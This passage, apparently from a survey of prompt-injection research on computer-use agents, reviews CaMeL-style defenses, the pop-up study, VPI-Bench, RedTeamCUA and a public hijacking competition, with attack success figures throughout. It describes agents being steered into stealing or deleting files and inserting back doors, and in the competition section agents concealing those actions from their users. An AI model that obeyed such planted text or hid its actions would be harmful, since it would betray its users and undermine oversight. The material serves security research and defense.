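Other researchers try to keep hostile text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Willison proposed one such design, which uses two models, in April 2023. A planner receives the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text, which the planner never receives.

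CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. Its planner writes a complete program for the task before the system opens any outside material. Ordinary software then runs the program and queries the quarantined model when the program needs information. The software also tracks which information came from untrusted sources, so that it can block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted information.

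This guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program. If the planner wrote steps only for finding and booking a room, no sentence on the booking site can make the agent order coffee. The guarantee doesn't cover the information the program uses. If the program checks whether the room is closed, a false notice can send the agent to another room.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, but the planner in this design never sees it. The planner therefore has to anticipate whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click, and write a program with a response to each. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents use text-based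 tools.

The protection made the system much less useful. On 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected system completed 57% when it had five attempts at each task and 28% when it had one. The 57% figure assumes that someone could pick out the successful attempt.

The protection was weaker too. In a text-based system, a rule can forbid sending an email to an unknown address because the request includes the action and the recipient, whereas a request to click at certain coordinates includes neither. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such rules out. They showed that a misleading page could steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for another purpose, which they called branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it. They tried two extra checks, but their attacks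 got past both.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness. In its test, a planner wrote a program that told the agent to upvote a forum post. Hostile content on the page misled the model that located the button, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post, even though the program ran exactly as written.

Choudhary et al. and Seip et al. have since built systems that let the planner see part of the screen. They cover anything an outsider could have written and show the planner the rest, such as menus and buttons, so it can adapt as the task proceeds. In Secure-CUA, the planner writes a short program for each step. If a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product description, the program fixes where the text will go before the quarantined model reads the review, so the review can determine only what the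 agent types.

Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers only what its rules identify as safe. If the planner needs something from a covered area, such as the name of a software package in a forum post, the system checks it against an independent source first. Both systems completed far more tasks than the version of CaMeL for computer use:

| Test | No protection | CaMeL for computer use | Newer system |
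|---|---|---|---|
| 36 OSWorld tasks (Seip and colleagues) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% or 38.9%, depending on the model (SA-CUA) |
| 400 website tasks (Choudhary and colleagues) | 55.12% | 13.17% | 53.55% (Secure-CUA) |

Secure-CUA completed almost as many tasks as an unprotected agent but took about three times as long. However, Choudhary and colleagues measured task completion without any attacks, and they wrote the rules for covering the screen by hand for four websites. Somebody would have to write or generate reliable rules for every other site. Choudhary and colleagues also proved mathematically that outside text can affect the agent only in ways the planner has allowed, assuming the rules cover everything an attacker controls.

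SA-CUA generates its rules automatically, and the table shows that this makes it cover more than it should. In a test on 160 screens, it covered all free text from outsiders, but also more than half of the trusted material. No attack succeeded against it in the researchers' tests. However, it does not protect confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information in public by mistake.

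For some tasks, none of these designs work. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions on the screen, those instructions define the task, and the system has nothing to check them against. Seip and colleagues also mention a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, when the agent can only learn whether a laptop meets it from the seller's description. The agent has to trust the seller, ask the user or give up.

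### Whether the problem can be solved

David C thinks that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", because training, detectors and markers all try to impose a distinction between instructions and content that the model doesn't have. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in other software, but he doubts that they can fix it in a language model.

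Foerster and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that strong security and usefulness can coexist. Secure-CUA's results support this for websites with reliable rules. Anthropic's published rates suggest that models are also getting better at resisting attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on injections from real web pages, the models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when they received its structure as well. However, the models only had to summarise pages, and most of the injections followed a few crude templates, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

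SQL injection is a partly encouraging precedent. According to David C, it was at its worst around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and is now rare on websites. But it became rare because programmers had a complete fix. An attacker can try a million entries against a properly written query and none will work. If an agent resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An average resistance rate that looks reassuring for most users may therefore offer little protection to someone whom attackers target repeatedly.

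David C therefore recommends limiting the damage, and passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a description that any employee can edit, the booking agent could do only what any employee may do. It could still book the room but not charge coffee to another department. The same rule would stop an email assistant from opening private files after reading a stranger's message, even when its user wanted it to answer the stranger's question from those files.

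## Experiments with pop-ups and pictures of text

If a model has trouble telling who wrote the words in a screenshot, an attacker has little need to hide malicious instructions. Two groups of researchers tested this by putting instructions in plain view on the screen, and the agents of the time often followed them.

### The pop-up study

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew fake pop-ups on the screens of agents doing ordinary tasks. They took 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, the collection Anthropic had used to test Claude, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a collection of website tasks. Agents had 15 steps to finish each OSWorld task and 30 for each VisualWebArena task.

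The experiments covered five models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the one that Anthropic released with computer use. In OSWorld, each model worked from plain screenshots in one set of runs, and from accessibility labels and tagged screenshots, in which buttons and other elements are numbered, in another. In VisualWebArena, the models always had the tags and labels.

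Each pop-up contained a few words to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click, and a label that made it look like a button. Agents that read accessibility labels also received a matching description. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew almost everything, including what the user had asked for and where the pop-up would appear. They added a pop-up to every screen that had room for one. Clicking a pop-up used up a step but had no other effect.

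On average, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. This attack success rate counts steps, so it isn't the share of tasks in which an attack worked. Task completion fell by 47% in relative terms, from about 35% of tasks to about 18%. The averages for the five models varied with the setting:

| Setting | Steps with a click on the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
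|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, plain screenshots | 93.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% |
| OSWorld, tags and labels | 92.4% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| VisualWebArena, tags and labels | 73.1% | 53.3% | 45.8% |

Task completion fell less in VisualWebArena because more than half of those tasks took five steps or fewer, so an agent could waste several clicks and still succeed. The agent could recover only because the pop-ups led nowhere. A real attack could have opened a fraudulent site or downloaded malware, so the completion rates understate the danger.

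To check whether the words mattered, Zhang and colleagues also tried pop-ups with no text, using GPT-4 Turbo in OSWorld and GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. The agents clicked on these in fewer than 4% of steps, which is strong evidence that they had been following the text. But GPT-4o still completed fewer VisualWebArena tasks with blank pop-ups (52.8%) than with none (63.9%). It completed 45.8% under the full attack, so blank pop-ups alone accounted for more than half of the loss.

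The 86% figure is close to a worst case, because real attackers would rarely know so much. When the attacker had to guess the user's request from what was on the screen, GPT-4 Turbo's rate in OSWorld fell from 93.3% to 53.9% with plain screenshots, and from 91.8% to 34.4% with tags and labels. GPT-4o's rate in VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate with plain screenshots was also only 11.3% when the pop-up did not specify its position. However, in that setting, a false virus alert unrelated to the user's request still got a click in 90% of steps, as long as it gave its position.

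The agents wrote down their reasoning before each action. In most of the successful attacks the researchers examined, this reasoning mentioned the spot or tag that the pop-up had told the agent to click. In one exception, the agent wrote that it would click on the departure city on an airline's website, which was the right next step, but then clicked where the pop-up had told it to. A safeguard that monitored only the agent's written reasoning would have missed this attack.

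### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

Zhang and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, but it made almost no difference. The attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo with plain screenshots rose from 93.3% to 95.9%, and the rate against GPT-4o in VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 60.3%. The researchers suspected that the agents couldn't distinguish a pop-up from the rest of the screen. A more specific warning, which also told the agent to ignore instructions to click, cut the rate by about a quarter on average.

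Repeating the warning at every step lowered the rate much further. But after the researchers slightly changed the attack, GPT-4 Turbo still clicked on the pop-up in 10.4% of steps and at least once in 44% of tasks.

In *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) gave GPT-4o a few worked examples in which an agent lists anything suspicious on the screen before choosing an action. The examples reduced the attack success rate from 58.3% to 5.1%, while an instruction to ignore pop-ups reduced it only to 53.8%. The examples helped Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about as much.

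However, the examples did not help GPT-4o complete more tasks under attack. It completed 40.3% with them and 41.7% without them. The attack success rate was still only 6.4% when the examples showed pop-ups that looked different from those in the test. But the pop-ups were fixed in advance, so no attacker was revising them to get around the defense.

### VPI-Bench

Because the pop-ups led nowhere, the study could not show whether an agent would go on to do real damage. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for visual prompt injection, followed each attack through to see whether the agent did. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each, the user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest hotel in New York or a summary of the day's news. The attacker's text appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and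 news sites, and as a message or an email on the other two.

This attacker knows nothing about the user's request or how the agent works. About a quarter of the attacks are designed to cause an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file, a fifth to extract private information, and the rest to do both.

In 219 cases, the text on the web page is meant to make the agent misuse the computer itself, for example by opening local files or running commands. Cao and colleagues ran these on Anthropic's computer-use software with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other 87 cases need only a browser, and for those they tested six models in Browser Use, an open-source program for running browser agents. They put invented private files on the test machine and in a Google Drive account for the agents to find.

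An attack counted as attempted if the agent took any action towards the attacker's goal, and as completed only if the agent carried out every step. If the attacker wants the agent to upload a file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads the file has attempted the attack without completing it. The attacker now has the file, so the completion rate leaves out some real harm.

Three language models read the log of each run and voted on both questions. The researchers checked 100 logs by hand and found that the majority vote was right about attempts 98% of the time and about completion 95% of the time.

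The table gives the percentage of attacks that each agent completed, followed by the percentage it attempted, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 / 47.8 | 36.7 / 59.4 | 16.7 / 19.4 | 46.2 / 59.0 | 37.2 / 38.5 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 / 5.6 | 12.2 / 17.8 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 51.3 / 53.9 | 44.9 / 46.2 |
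| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5 / 100 | 84.2 / 100 | 96.5 / 100 | 76.7 / 80.0 | 50.0 / 56.7 |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 87.7 / 100 | 84.2 / 100 | 49.1 / 94.7 | 60.0 / 66.7 | 40.0 / 45.0 |
| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 | 96.5 / 100 | 16.7 / 23.3 | 36.7 / 41.7 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 / 100 | 84.2 / 100 | 84.2 / 94.7 | 73.3 / 86.7 | 46.7 / 56.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 / 100 | 86.0 / 98.3 | 87.7 / 100 | 53.3 / 63.3 | 30.0 / 50.0 |
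| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 / 100 | 75.4 / 100 | 82.5 / 100 | 70.0 / 80.0 | 41.7 / 56.7 |

These rates are outdated, since every model in the table is more than a year old and later models do far better on other tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In *SIR* (2026), a fixed, hand-written injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 only 4% of the time, though a self-improving attack program reached 24%.

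The table's email column combines two user tasks with very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.7% is the average of the 96.7% of attacks it attempted when the user had asked it to reply to emails and the 16.7% it attempted when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so a planted request to send another could seem like part of the task.

A low completion rate can also reflect incompetence. Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically to operate computers. It attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and 70% of those on Messenger but completed none, because it couldn't carry out the steps.

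### Protections in VPI-Bench

The computer-use agents resisted pop-ups much better than the browser agents did, which Cao and colleagues credit to Anthropic's training and classifiers. They ran only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both programs. Its results on Amazon support their explanation, since it completed 31.7% of attacks with Anthropic's software and 100% with Browser Use. But on Messenger it completed 46.2% with Anthropic's software and 16.7% with Browser Use, and on email the two rates were about the same. The comparison is rough because the two programs faced different attacks and the browser agents had only ten Messenger cases.

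On Booking.com, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the attack and declined to act in 64.4% of cases, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 16.7%. Both recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks that came by email.

Cao and colleagues also added a warning about prompt injection to the system prompt, which lowered the rates for some agents on some sites and raised them for others. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a computer-use agent. The agent completed an average of 33.7% of attacks without the warning and 33.0% with it. On BBC News the rate fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but on Amazon it rose from 31.7% to 42.2%.

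In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the warnings from both studies failed to protect a browser agent built on a small open model, as did Yang and colleagues' worked examples.

### Visible to the agent and to its user

The best evidence that a picture of text can hijack an agent comes from runs in which the agent had little information besides screenshots. In the pop-up study, agents given plain screenshots, with no code or labels, clicked the pop-ups in 93% of steps. In VPI-Bench, Anthropic's computer-use agents, which also worked from screenshots, completed up to 51% of the attacks on one platform. The benchmark's browser agents had rates of up to 100%, but they could also read the attacker's words in the page code, so those rates don't isolate the effect of the image.

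Buying an advertisement or sending an email may therefore be enough for an attack, which doesn't require invisible text or a flaw in the website. A tool that searched pages for text hidden from the user would not have flagged these screenshots, because the instructions were visible.

Users may also notice these attacks, because the pop-ups and pictures appear on the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang expected experienced people to find their pop-ups suspicious, but argued that this hardly matters if the agent works with little or no supervision. Cao, Lim and colleagues assumed that nobody was watching, but acknowledged that a real user might see the message and step in. Neither group tested whether users would notice the attacks or intervene.

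One study suggests that supervision helps against a related problem, manipulative website design, though not mainly because people notice the manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having identified the manipulation.

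People supervising an agent noticed less than people who did the tasks themselves. When asked about the manipulative designs, supervisors said they hadn't noticed them in 66% of their answers, compared with 59% for people working alone. Some had looked only at the item the agent selected. Others kept switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Supervisors like these could easily overlook a planted sentence elsewhere on the page, but might still catch the strange click that followed it if the agent paused long enough for someone to intervene.

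## RedTeamCUA: agents that use both the web and the operating system

Rehberger's demonstration and VPI-Bench both included attacks that began on a web page and then affected the computer itself. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built specifically for this kind of attack. The Ohio State University study first appeared in May 2025, and the researchers have since added newer models.

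### Joining the web to the operating system

Liao and colleagues thought that earlier test environments left these attacks out. Benchmarks on imitation websites, such as WASP and VWA-Adv, had no operating system behind the browser, so an agent couldn't harm the user's files. OSWorld had a full desktop, but its browser could reach the live internet, where a test attack might harm real people. OS-Harm used OSWorld for some attacks that crossed from the web to the desktop, so it had the same drawback. It also relied on a language model to judge whether an attack had worked, and an injection might mislead that model too.

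The new environment connects OSWorld's virtual machine to private copies of three web platforms: a forum similar to Reddit, the document-sharing service ownCloud, and the workplace messaging program Rocket.Chat. The copies run in containers, isolated from the real sites. Before each test, scripts put the attacker's text on the platform and the files the attack targets on the virtual machine. The attack can then run to completion without hurting anyone.

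The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, and knows nothing about the user or the agent. This attacker is in a much weaker position than the one in the pop-up study, who usually knew the user's request. However, many of the attacks name a particular file that the researchers made sure existed. A real attacker would have to guess which files exist, although some system files are on almost every machine.

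### The benchmark

The benchmark has nine user tasks, three for each platform. Each task requires the agent to look something up and then act on it by installing software, changing a setting or setting up a project. In one, the agent has to ask an IT specialist on Rocket.Chat how to change the default text editor, and then change it.

There are 24 attacker goals, which the researchers sorted by the security property each one violates:

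- Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it. Five goals involve sending the attacker a file.
- Integrity means protecting data from unauthorised changes. Fourteen goals involve deleting, altering or locking files.
- Availability means keeping a system working for the people who need it. Five goals involve disruption, such as stopping a service or filling up the disk.

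Combining every task with every goal gives 216 scenarios. Each user request has a vague and a detailed version, and each attack is written both in plain language and as code, which makes 864 examples.

After a run, a script checks the state of the machine, for instance whether a file still exists. An injection can't trick the script into giving a wrong result. But the script can't detect failed attempts, so GPT-4o reads the log and judges whether the agent attempted the attacker's goal. The attempt rate therefore depends on the kind of judge that the researchers criticised in OS-Harm.

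### How incompetence can pass for safety

An attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the planted text, tries to follow it and manages to do so:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{reach})\times P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{reach})\times P(\text{complete}\mid\text{attempt})$$

Only the middle factor measures resistance to injection. Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks, all containing hostile text. The first agent often gets lost, so it reaches the text in only 40 tasks, tries to follow it in 30 and succeeds in 15. The second reaches the text in all 100 tasks, tries to follow it in 20 and succeeds in all 20.

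The first agent tried to obey 75% of the hostile texts it saw, compared with only 20% for the second. It looks slightly safer because its attack success rate is 15% and the second agent's is 20%, but the rate is lower only because it usually failed to complete the attacks it attempted. If its developer fixed those failures and changed nothing else, its attack success rate would rise to 75%.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that, in some categories of harm, the open model OpenCUA-72B had a slightly lower attack success rate than the smaller OpenCUA-32B. In the logs, the 72B model would correctly identify the command it was supposed to run and then run an unrelated one.

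To remove the first factor, Liao and colleagues ran their main tests in a "decoupled" setting, where prepared actions bring the agent to the hostile page before it takes over. They also checked beforehand that every agent could do the user's tasks without an attack. Like VPI-Bench, the study reports attempts and completions separately. WASP had already made a similar distinction on websites. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP counts how often an injection diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent completes the attacker's task.

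### Attempts and completions

The researchers tested some models with OSWorld's general-purpose agent software and others as specialised computer-use agents, with their developers' own tools. They ran each example three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once:

| Agent | Attacks attempted | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general software | 92.5% | 66.2% |
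| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general software | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general software | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, every request approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The completion rate can be misleading. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer attacks than the general version but attempted more. It may have completed fewer partly because each run in the decoupled setting ended after ten steps. A specialised agent typically uses one step per click, whereas the general software can put several actions into one step.

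The gap between attempted and completed attacks was widest for confidentiality, because stealing a file takes several operations. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88% of these attacks and completed none. No agent completed one on ownCloud. On Rocket.Chat, which is designed for sending things to people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a third of them with the general software. A more capable agent, or perhaps just one allowed more steps, could complete many of the thefts that these agents only attempted.

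The success rates per run are lower. Of the attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 42.9% succeeded in at least one of three runs, 32.5% in at least two and 21.6% in all three, which averages about 32% per run. Operator's rate per run was about 3%.

The user's wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. When all of Operator's requests for approval were granted, it completed 41.4% of attacks if the user's request was vague and 21.1% if it was detailed. When the user asked the agent only to name the right command and not to run anything, the computer-use versions of both Claude models completed no attacks, while GPT-4o still completed 37%.

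### The defenses tested

Operator's low attack success rate depends on its user. Operator asks for approval before critical actions, and a separate safety check pauses the agent when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the safety check fired, or if Operator asked for approval while pursuing the attacker's goal. This assumes that the user reads every request and decides correctly. When every request was approved, as it would be by a user who clicks through them all, the attack success rate was four times as high. Most users probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

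The researchers ran their other tests of defenses on the 50 examples that had succeeded most often across the agents, so the attack success rates are much higher than for the whole benchmark. LlamaFirewall, a small text classifier, flagged none of the 50 hostile pages. PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to look for injections, caught 30% at best. With GPT-4.1, it caught 28% from the accessibility labels and 2% from screenshots.

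A warning in the system prompt nearly halved the attack success rate, but about 50% of the attacks still worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator when every request was approved. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions, attempted 52% of the attacks and completed 32%. It also completed only 68% of the user's tasks, so its apparent resistance was partly an inability to finish tasks.

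A defense can lower attack success by stopping an agent from doing much. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which tests a method for catching and correcting an agent's stray actions, therefore uses the same 50 examples to measure both how often the attacker succeeds and how often the user's task gets done.

### From the start of the task

The researchers also ran the 50 examples from the beginning, with up to 50 steps, so that the agent had to find the hostile page on its own. Attack success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% in the decoupled setting to 50%. Operator's rate fell from 46% to 10%, or from 94% to 42% with every request approved. In all the successful attacks on these agents, the agent also completed the user's task.

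Liao and colleagues then went through each run by hand. Their counts make it possible to work out how often an agent tried to obey the text once it had found it:

| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored or recognised the attack | Tried and failed | Completed the attack | Attempts among runs that reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 32 of 35 (91%) |
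| Operator, every request approved | 11 | 16 | 2 | 21 | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (46 runs) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The attack success rate was 83% for Opus 4.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally likely to try to follow the injected text once they saw it. Opus 4.5 had the higher rate because it was much better at finding the page and carrying out the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always found the page, but ten of its runs stopped suddenly for no clear reason.

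In the first version of the paper, the researchers warned that more capable agents would be more dangerous unless defenses also improved, and the results for Opus 4.5 supported this warning. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, reaching the hostile text every time. But it explicitly identified half of the injections as attacks and continued with the user's task, which Opus 4.5 had done three times.

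### Later models

Models have become much more resistant since then, though unevenly. Alibaba's Qwen Team and Xlang Lab ran the benchmark on several 2026 models for *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The attack success rate was 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 36.6% for the Qwen Team's own Qwen3.7. These rates aren't comparable with those for the 50 riskiest examples.

On ownCloud, Opus 4.8 completed 97.9% of the users' tasks and 0.7% of the attacks, so incompetence can't explain its low attack rate. GPT-5.5 completed every user task there and 37.2% of the attacks. The results for Rocket.Chat are harder to interpret. None of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but it completed fewer than half of the users' tasks, and *Qwen-CUA* cautions that an agent's failures can lower attack success on that platform.

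Recent models seem particularly vulnerable to attacks in shared documents, whereas the 2025 agents were most vulnerable to attacks in chat messages. Seip and colleagues adapted some of the benchmark's tasks and found that attacks in a shared PDF succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 76% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the other two platforms, attacks succeeded in between 13% and 38% of tasks.

More capable models are not reliably more or less resistant to prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for indirect injection, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition, concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

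The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, and newer models may have learned to spot that style of attack. On 50 of its forum cases, *SIR* found that the original injections succeeded 16% of the time against Opus 4.6 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 54% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on a different set of 1,024 browser tasks and found that fixed injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks against any of them. With up to 64 attempts per task, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 95.4% against the least resistant. But many of those attacks only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker had to get the agent to change something in an application, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 7.9%.

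Resistance to prompt injection learned in a browser may not extend to the rest of the computer. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they worked on websites, and none succeeded. When the same models worked as coding agents, handwritten attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban argues that developers have concentrated on protecting the browser because attackers target it heavily. The agents in RedTeamCUA read the attack in a browser but often carry it out at a command line, so browser tests alone could miss their vulnerability there.

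Results from robotics fit that explanation. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family that controlled robot arms. Indirect injections succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time, regardless of how much reasoning the models did.

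## A public competition to hijack agents

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the attacks themselves. In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack an agent. Its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran for three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and the organisers published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

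### The scenarios

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use text-based tools, such as an email assistant or a smart-home controller. Another 15 involved coding agents, which edit software and run commands. In the other eight, a computer-use agent worked from screenshots. The organisers built simple websites for these, including booking systems and dashboards for moderating content. The attacker could write in a sidebar, an advertisement or another place an outsider might control.

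The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. An attacker might have to get an agent sorting email to mark an important message as read, or get an agent fixing a bug to add a back door, a hidden way into the software. An agent that refused everything unrelated to its task could therefore still fall for these attacks.

Each scenario began partway through a task. The participant could read the conversation so far, knew exactly which action the attack should trigger, and wrote the text for one fixed spot in the material the agent was about to read. The agent had one turn, in which it could take several actions. Participants could watch the result and revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

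After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

The organisers call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know much less about the user's task. But the average includes many experiments and weak attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than 3.2%. The organisers suspect that a small number of skilled participants had a large effect on the results.

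### Why the agent had to hide the attack

The competition counted an attack as successful only if it made the agent take the harmful action and leave that action out of its final answer. In the meeting-room example, the agent never mentioned the coffee it had ordered.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox contains the attack. If the attack works, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary still looks sensible, so the user misses the deadline.

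A user could find out what happened by reading the record of the agent's actions, but the organisers think these records are too long and complicated for most people to check. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that attacks do real damage at scale when nobody detects them. A user who doesn't know about an attack won't know to cancel an order or change a password, and may send the agent back to the same page.

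A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which covered concealment and sometimes whether the agent had misled the user about its actions. The answer had to score above 7 on every criterion for the attack to succeed. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program's check, so attacks in those could succeed without concealment, and two used only the language model's scores.

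Where both checks applied, the success rate was the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{harmful action})\times P(\text{answer passes}\mid\text{harmful action})$$

The competition counted an attack as failed if the agent took the harmful action but admitted it in its answer, even though a user whose agent deletes a file has still lost the file. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed this check in about 53% of those cases, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's answer passed in only 23.7% of such cases. Its overall rate was 0.5%, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the overall rate.

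### Results by model and setting

The organisers tested 13 models: three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, two of Amazon's Nova models, and four models that anyone can download (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign). Developers have since replaced most of them. The website hid the models' names from participants so they could not target a particular company's model.

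Participants successfully attacked all 13 models. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Rates were also low for the other Claude and GPT models. These figures leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

In about 12,000 attempts, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 remaining scenarios, or 35%. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successful attacks accumulated fairly steadily throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

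Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts against computer-use agents, 4.82% against agents with text-based tools, and 2.51% against coding agents. Rates varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with text-based tools. For Opus 4.5, the strongest, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. Attacks on both models therefore succeeded almost twice as often in computer use as with text-based tools, even though the overall rate was lower for computer use.

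Eight scenarios are a small sample, and three of the models couldn't take part in them because they couldn't read images. The organisers also suspect that realism affected the results. They built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, so these may have looked more like the material developers use in safety training than the computer-use scenarios did, which took place on websites made for the competition.

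The organisers asked companies to turn off any filters they run by default, so the competition tested models without their usual protections. For all but three of the models, the organisers also turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three, so a lack of extended reasoning doesn't explain its poor result.

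### Capability and resistance

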